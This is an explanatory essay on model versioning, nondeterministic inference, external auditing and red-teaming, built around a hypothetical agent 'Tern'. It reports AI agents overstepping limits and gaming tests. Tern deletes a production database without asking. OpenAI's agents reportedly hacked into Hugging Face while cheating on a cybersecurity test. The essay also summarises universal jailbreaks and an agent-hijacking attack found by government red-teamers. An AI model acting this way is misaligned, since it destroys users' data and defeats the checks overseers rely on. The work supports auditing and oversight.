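*Backward compatibility*, part of OpenAI's developer reference, warns that behaviour will differ between snapshots. The same instructions could work differently after a move from gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The reference recommends that developers write tests for their own applications and use pinning, which means requesting a snapshot by its full name.

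Pinning works only until the developer retires the snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. From the date in its name to its shutdown date, gpt-4-0613 lasts 40 months, gpt-5-2025-08-07 lasts 16, and gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 lasted less than ten. A customer's own fine-tuned version stops working when OpenAI retires the base model.

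Results are hard to check once the model that produced them has been retired. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. Missing code or data can also prevent reproduction, so these counts don't show how much the original model snapshots would have helped.

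### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

A model's name can mislead people about which version was tested, even on the day of release. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417, the second highest on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. But that rating was for Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version Meta had tuned for conversation, and the weights that Meta let people download were different.

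Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd. The original rating was probably fair for the system people voted on, but the public couldn't get that system. If Meta had published a file hash next to the rating, anyone with the downloaded weights could have found the mismatch within minutes.

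### Different answers from the same weights

Even if the hash matches and the system has no memory, the same weights can give different answers to the same question. One reason is that the software running a language model deliberately picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities the model calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

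The same model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers sent an open model with 235 billion weights the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

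The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the size of the batch because adjusting it saves time, so the number of other people using the server can change somebody's answer.

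Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had explained this slightly differently in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, saying that the order depends on which of the chip's many parallel calculations finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because the calculations that produce an answer give exactly the same result when the server repeats the same batch. Both agree that rounding is the underlying problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that fixing the seed, the starting number for the random choices, makes sampling repeatable but does not control batch size.

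To measure the effect on test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. At a common 16-bit precision, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model varied by about 1 point. Reasoning models are more sensitive because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a near-tie between two possible tokens can change everything that follows. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but on another "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a point.

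Tern's failure bound can still hold despite this kind of variation. The testers already treat Tern's responses as random, so a little more randomness doesn't matter as long as the probability of an unwanted deletion stays the same. The variation matters more to a tester who runs each question once on two versions and counts every changed answer as a regression, since a few of those changes may come from a busier server.

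Developers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest such set-up took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for another implementation and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A company would need a strong reason to accept such a slowdown for ordinary traffic.

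### Three faults in August 2025

The software that runs a model can also make its answers worse. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping faults in its infrastructure (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going wrongly to servers set up for a much longer context window. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

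On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. In the same week, a change to the software that picks tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug could remove the most probable token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

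Customers who bought the same model from different companies had different experiences. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The corrupted tokens affected neither service.

Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests and an initial release to a small group, didn't catch the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores hardly moved, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025), quoting Anthropic's status page, reports that bugs affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours and that the longest-running Sonnet 4 fault lasted almost a month. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, which would cover faults that appear only under real load.

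### A full version record

To know which system they tested, testers have to record everything that can change its behaviour. The last column of the table gives a change that each part of the record would reveal.

| Part of the system | What to record | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the base model and of any adapter | Tern's new checkpoint in April |
| Instructions | Full text, with a revision number | The line in May about unnecessary questions |
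| Tools | Name and version of each tool | Tern's new ability to run commands |
| Filters | Version and strictness of each filter | The different safeguards on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Routing | The rules, and which model and server answered | Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers |
| Serving software | Software and compiler versions, chip type, precision, sampling settings | Thai words in English answers |
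| Memory state | A copy or hash of the stored notes | "User does not want confirmation before deleting" |

Most of this is routine in software engineering, where teams keep every revision of their code. They can easily keep a model's instructions the same way. When OpenAI announced that it would stop storing reusable prompts for its customers, it told them to move the prompts into their own code, where their usual revision history would cover them. Tools that other companies run are harder to track. A search engine, for example, can change its results without issuing a version number.

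The company could compute one hash for the whole record, so that any change to any part would produce a new identifier. But Ben's Tern would then get a new identifier every time it saved a note, and a new compiler would change every customer's identifier overnight. The testers can't repeat 3,000 tasks each time. They can use a full record to see that something has changed and where to look, but they still need some way to judge whether the change affects behaviour.

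### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders don't have this record and have to infer changes from the answers they get. The simplest way is to ask the same questions again months later. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. When they asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

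The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Every number in the test was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither version could do the task, and they guessed in opposite directions. Many of the June programs failed because GPT-4 had put formatting marks around the code, and the study's researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

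The researchers later added composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of this to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. The objection therefore discredits the most dramatic figure, but not the finding that the model changed. It also matters less for versioning than for the public argument, because a customer whose software runs GPT-4's code directly has a broken product whether the model lost a skill or gained a habit, and Tern's deletion test measures a habit anyway. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison in the ordinary way, because OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026.

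Comparing whole samples of answers avoids the choice of a single score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference, such as the published weights or last month's service, and from the service as it is today. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

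The version that worked best measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.

Suppose the old Tern is given the same request twice and answers "Shall I delete these" and "Shall I remove these", while today's Tern answers "I will delete these" and "I will remove these". Compared word by word, the two old answers match in three positions, as do the two new ones. An old and a new answer match in 1.5 positions on average. The statistic is therefore 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. If all four answers came from one version, the statistic would average zero.

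To see whether chance could explain a value of 3, the tester shuffles the answers into new groups and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, which give values of 3, 0 and −3. The real grouping gives the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are far too few to rule out chance. Gao and colleagues used about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts.

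In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money) and watermarking. It was much worse at detecting the mild rounding from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which is further evidence that an update affects unrelated text.

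In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers from a different distribution than the answers Meta's published weights produce. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's services passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI. A failed test doesn't mean that a service is worse, since the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test.

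Later work has raised doubts about the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on providers that secretly answer some requests with a quantized model. For smaller models, the test caught this less than 20% of the time and usually closer to 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It could also find a large distance between two copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because their serving software differed. The paper treats this as a false alarm, which is right if the tester wants to know whether the provider swapped the weights. But the result is useful to a customer who wants to know whether an earlier test still applies, because different serving software can change behaviour, as it did at Anthropic.

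The rank-based uniformity test, a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues, needs a reference copy of the model that the tester can run. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester gets one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. If the service runs the same model, each rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If they cluster at one end, something differs. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra to use as the reference, so outsiders have to save answers and compare later ones with them, or persuade the company to provide the stronger proof that an auditor might require.

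Small samples also miss rare faults. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were being misrouted, a sample of 250 independent requests would have contained about two of them. Testers who care about one behaviour get better evidence by counting it directly. If an update raises Tern's rate of unrequested deletions from 0.1% to 2.1%, 250 deletion tasks will produce about five unrequested deletions, where the old version would usually have produced none. Five would be strong evidence of a change, even though they would barely affect the sample's average similarity.

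### New and modified models in law

A regulator also has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and that it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. Under this rule, if Tern's maker built Tern 2 by training Tern further, Tern, Tern 2 and every nightly version would count as one model. The maker would have to keep the documentation up to date throughout.

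The rule is different for a company that modifies someone else's model. As a guide, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to make a change, not the change's effect. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, which took far less than a third of the original computing power.

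California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies. A company could count any update that changes the results of its safety tests, or it could set the threshold so high that it rarely has to report. Because the phrase applies to the model, Tern's new instructions in May and its memory feature in June would probably not count, however much they changed its behaviour.

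Both laws use training compute to decide which models deserve the most attention. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that continual learning would undermine this approach. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do when training ends. If the model then gains abilities from its work in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory, compute is no longer a good guide to what it can do. Each user's copy would also develop differently, so there would be at least as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could be "the nail in the coffin" for rules that apply model by model.

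The Commission's lifecycle rule partly solves the problem of having so many copies, because a million copies that one provider keeps updating could legally remain one model. But it doesn't help anyone find the copy that has become dangerous, and it assumes that the provider makes the changes. If a model learned on a user's own computer, the user would be making the changes, but wouldn't become a provider because the learning would use far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

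Wilf-Townsend gives an example about liability. A developer makes sure that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and is the least able of the three to notice it. The companies that know most about frontier models now also control what those models can do, which makes them the obvious party to regulate. Learning in use would move some of that control to people who lack that knowledge. It would also weaken rules that govern a company's general conduct instead of its individual models, since the important changes could happen after the company had finished its work.

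He presents all this as speculation and acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than better memory. But better memory is less reassuring than he suggests, given how much stored notes changed the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the permission experiments. If regulators did respond, he expects pressure to monitor systems continuously, examine individual users' copies, or restrict how developers let their models change. He warns that monitoring individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns. For example, to find out why one copy of a system like Tern had stopped asking before it deleted files, an inspector would have to read what it had stored about its user.

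## Auditing a system that keeps changing

An inspector who reads a system's stored notes to explain a deletion is doing part of an audit. A full audit requires more than an outside test. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called auditing. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release, and METR didn't have the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

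### The steps of an audit

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Tern asks before it deletes files, and Tern's maker brings in an auditor. The maker and the auditor first agree on the scope. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from one component, and want auditors to cover a company's hardware and decision-making as well as its models. An audit of Tern's weights alone would have missed the instruction the product team added in May. But a wider scope makes results less certain. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. Keeping the weights fixed removes one of those sources.

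The auditor then needs access to the system. Outside researchers can usually only enter inputs and read outputs, while trusted auditors may also see documents and run controlled tests. With a fixed model, one period of access can be enough, because the model doesn't change afterward. For a system that learns, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says auditors would need continuous access to the current weights, the training data and the update process.

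Auditors get evidence from tests, documents and people. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Nobody can repeat an interview exactly, but anyone with a fixed model can repeat a test. Suppose one auditor finds no unwanted deletions by Tern in 3,000 tasks and another finds nine in a different 3,000. If Tern is fixed and the tests are equally hard, each failure was equally likely to turn up in either test, so the chance that all nine would turn up in the second is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. The tests or the grading therefore probably differ, and the auditors can find out by exchanging tasks and running them on the same checkpoint. If Tern learned something between the two tests, both auditors may be right, and exchanging tasks now would only test a third version of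 Tern.

An audit finding also depends on a standard, and rerunning a test won't settle a dispute about which standard to use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants, and the tool's developer used the same data to argue that it was fair.

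Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. In one group, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and a tool flags 500 people, of whom 400 reoffend. In another group, 200 of 1,000 reoffend, and the tool flags 200, of whom 160 reoffend. In both groups, 20% of the people it flags don't reoffend. But among all the people who don't reoffend, it wrongly flags 100 of 500 in the first group (20%) and 40 of 800 in the second (5%). With shared data, the two sides can at least see that they disagree about the definition of fairness.

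Finally, the report needs a date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important one fails, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The assumption that Tern's weights match a certain hash could hold for a year if Tern were fixed, but it would fail the next day if Tern learned every night.

### Proof that users get the audited model

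A dishonest company could give the auditor a careful version of Tern and its customers a faster one. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly in tests than on the road. Version records and outside comparisons of Tern's answers offer some protection, but a company can falsify its own records, and the comparisons can miss small changes.

Of the stronger checks, a hash commitment takes the least effort. The company publishes the hash of Tern's weights, and the auditor checks that the file it tests has the same hash. The company can't later pass off a different file as the audited one. If Tern has 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 200 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process it in less than four minutes. But the commitment doesn't show which file the company's servers are running.

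Trusted hardware can show whether a server is running the audited model. Some chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When a server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with the key. If that software also hashes the weights, a customer can compare both hashes with the audit report. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for larger models. The main weakness is physical access to the servers, which the company being audited usually controls. TEE.fail, an attack demonstrated in October 2025, used such access to extract secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

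A company can use cryptography to prove which weights produced an answer, without customers having to trust the hardware. It commits to its weights and attaches a mathematical proof to the answer, which customers can check without seeing the weights. Producing these proofs is far too slow for ordinary use. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which would normally answer within seconds. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so the company has to convert the model first, which can slightly change its answers.

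A company could still feasibly prove which model produced each answer in a random sample that the auditor picks after customers have received the answers. If the company had used another model for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

These techniques can also identify a version of a learning system. Tern's maker could publish a new hash every night, and a customer could confirm that a server was running the 14 August version. But if the auditor examined the March version, the customer would know only that the two versions differ. Research on better evidence is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a May meeting at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed which technical foundations could produce evidence about AI systems from training through deployment.

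### One incident, investigated twice

On 14 August, Tern deletes a customer's production database without asking, and an investigator has to find out why. Suppose first that Tern's weights are fixed. The company has logged everything Tern received, including the instructions, stored notes, request and tool results. The investigator gives the same text to the archived version in an isolated copy of the customer's system. Tern's responses are partly random, so she does this 1,000 times. She then removes parts of the text and repeats the test. The results below are invented.

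| Text given to Tern | Deletions without asking in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 300 |
| Without May's line about unnecessary questions | 180 |
| Without the stored note about confirmation | 20 |
| Without either | 1 |

The note was the main cause, and May's instruction made its effect worse. The company can correct both and rerun the test to check that the repair works.

Suppose Tern also learns every night. Given the full log, the version the auditor examined in March deletes without asking in 50 of 1,000 runs. The current version, after three more weeks of learning, does so in 600. The investigator can't infer from either figure how Tern behaved on 14 August, so she needs the checkpoint from that day. When she runs it with the same log, it again deletes without asking in 300 of 1,000 runs.

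But she can no longer explain everything by removing the note and the instruction, because part of the cause may be in the weights. She therefore runs the same input on checkpoints from earlier nights. If one night's training caused the change, she can find it among 128 nights in seven steps by halving the interval each time. She can then repeat that night's training without the suspect data, such as sessions from a customer who accepts every suggestion, and see whether the habit disappears. This requires the training data, its order, the software and the seed. If the habit grew slightly every night, removing any one night's data will make almost no difference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that it would then be harder to tell whether the original training, later learning or a combination of the two caused the harm, while liability rules assume that somebody made a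 decision.

Incomplete records already delay investigations. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There may be many more such investigations. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

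### Records, storage and privacy

To investigate any incident in the way described, Tern's maker would have to keep:

- the version record for every session, with the full text Tern received and its tools' results;
- every checkpoint that served customers;
- each user's notes as they stood at the time, and the conversations they came from;
- the data, order, software and seed for each update.

The storage cost depends mostly on whether users share one set of weights. The table shows the cost of storing one copy every night for a year, assuming a million users and a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

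| What the company keeps | Size per night | Total after a year | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes, 10 kilobytes per user | 10 GB | 3.65 TB | $73 |
| One shared set of weights | 200 GB | 73 TB | $1,460 |
| A separate 100-megabyte adapter per user | 100 TB | 36,500 TB | $730,000 |

A company could easily afford the first two. Privacy is a harder problem, because the training data would include customers' code and conversations, and the company would have to keep them for as long as an incident might come to light. The archive would attract thieves. If a customer asked the company to delete her data, it would have to refuse or leave a gap in the record. Deleting her conversations might not be enough, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and the archived checkpoints would still contain whatever it had memorised.

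### Auditing as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a rule, and using the results to guide the next update. But a company that tests often enough will eventually get a false alarm. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

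Sequential methods, which the paper recommends building on, avoid this. In a simple version, the auditor tests the claim that Tern's failure rate is at most 0.1% by keeping a score that starts at 1. Whenever Tern deletes without asking, the auditor multiplies the score by 10, because that failure is ten times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%. Whenever Tern asks, the auditor multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. While the true rate stays at or below 0.1%, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. Two failures in the first 100 tasks would bring the score to about 41, which is strong evidence that Tern's failure rate is above 0.1%.

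The method works even if Tern changes every night, because the failure rate may vary as long as it never goes above 0.1%. But the score reacts slowly to new failures after a long run without any. After 1,000 tasks without a failure it is about 0.0001, and it would take six failures in quick succession to bring it to 20. The auditor can restart the score every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

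Deleting without asking is also easy to define, but safety in general is much harder, and Vadlamani and colleagues call the lack of trusted definitions a central problem. If another AI model judges the responses, somebody has to audit that model too. Their paper sets out a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works on a commercial system that learns from its users.

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how to organise such work. Their project comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a nonprofit trying to make outside auditing of advanced AI effective and universal. They suggest periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for things that change fast. Tern 2 would have triggered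 a review in April, and automated monitoring could have caught the new instruction in May, but neither would necessarily have caught one programmer's note in June.

They also define four levels of assurance. The lowest, a time-limited audit of a system, is the best that current practice offers. At the highest, auditors verify continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and acknowledges that the top two aren't feasible yet. Some of its co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

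### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly promised the same. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

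Even METR isn't allowed to see customer data, which would seriously restrict its audit of a system that learned from its users. METR's staff could study the learning procedure, but in a case like Tern's they couldn't read the programmer's note or the sessions that changed the weights.

In a separate review of Anthropic, METR interviewed staff and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown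 Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover shorter and narrower assessments. Apollo's six people can see training checkpoints and the reasoning and rewards recorded in training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study models' internal activity during training. Apollo and METR can therefore watch behaviour change from one checkpoint to the next, which is much of what an auditor of a learning system would have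 to do. However, these models are changing because OpenAI is training them, and a system that learns separately from each customer would be far more work to follow.

Critics say this is well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved staff and can't read internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

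The limits on interviews matter because employees can tell an auditor what the documents leave out. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

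### Independence, legal duties and cost

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Another embedded evaluator will be Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with.

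An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on being invited back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

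Laws could make audits less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits, whereas OpenAI's current assessments are pilots that it could decide not to renew. A yearly audit suits safety culture and written procedures much better than the weights of a Tern updated nightly. The auditor would examine only one version out of 365 unless the audit also covered the update logs and a random sample of checkpoints. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. This could make unsuitable auditors easier to identify, but enrolment wouldn't give auditors access to checkpoints.

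Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that higher levels of assurance cost more and that the number of qualified auditors would have to grow quickly. Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Apollo's team of six did two person-years of work over four months, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A small company that downloads an open model and lets it learn from customers has a stronger objection, since it would need the same kinds of records and much the same expertise on a far smaller budget.

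## Red-teaming and the need for a stable target

Auditors check a system against an agreed standard, while red-teamers look for failures that no standard covers yet. Red-teamers can work with fewer records, but they still have to know which system they attacked. Suppose that on Monday a red-teamer gets Tern to delete a folder without asking first, and on Tuesday can't repeat it. The company may have fixed the fault, the red-teamer may have been lucky on Monday, or Tern may have learned something overnight.

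### From threat list to retest

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) red-teamed OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, as defined by OpenAI's policies, from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 that August. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on a range of harmful requests. To speed up the search, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some of the usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans so that AISI could continue after attempts that would get an ordinary attacker banned.

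AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI assessed them and responded by making software fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and further training its classifiers. AISI then attacked the strengthened version. The table lists the steps of such a campaign.

| Step | What happens | Must the target hold still? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list | The team decides which harms and attackers to consider | No |
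| Search | Red-teamers try inputs and situations that might cause those harms | Partly, because lessons from one attempt may not apply to a changed system |
| Reproduction | They repeat a successful attack | Yes |
| Severity rating | They judge how bad the harm is and how reliably the attack works | Yes |
| Fix | The developer changes the system | Apart from the fix, yes |
| Retest | Red-teamers repeat the attack and try variants | Yes, and users must get the version that passed |

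A red-teamer may need several tries to reproduce a successful attack, even when nothing has changed. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (May 2026) describes 400 automated attacks on the same vulnerable system. GPT-4o-mini broke in fully in 56% of its runs, so a single repeat of a successful attack would have failed 44% of the time even though the vulnerability was still there. Five failures in a row would be good evidence that somebody had fixed it, because that would happen less than 2% of the time otherwise. A red-teamer can draw that conclusion only if all five attempts were on the same version.

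Testers may also need time to establish how serious a vulnerability is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If the product had changed before CAISI finished working on the combination, CAISI might have recorded two serious vulnerabilities as harmless.

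OpenAI changed the safeguards repeatedly over the months of AISI's campaign. This did little harm to the testing because the changes were deliberate responses to what AISI had found, and AISI could test again after each one. A campaign needs a target that stays fixed for a round of testing, which may last only a week or two.

Even a developer that works this way can fail to get its final safeguards verified. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking the final set-up, according to *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* from The Decoder. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the updates worked.

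### Faults found and faults missed

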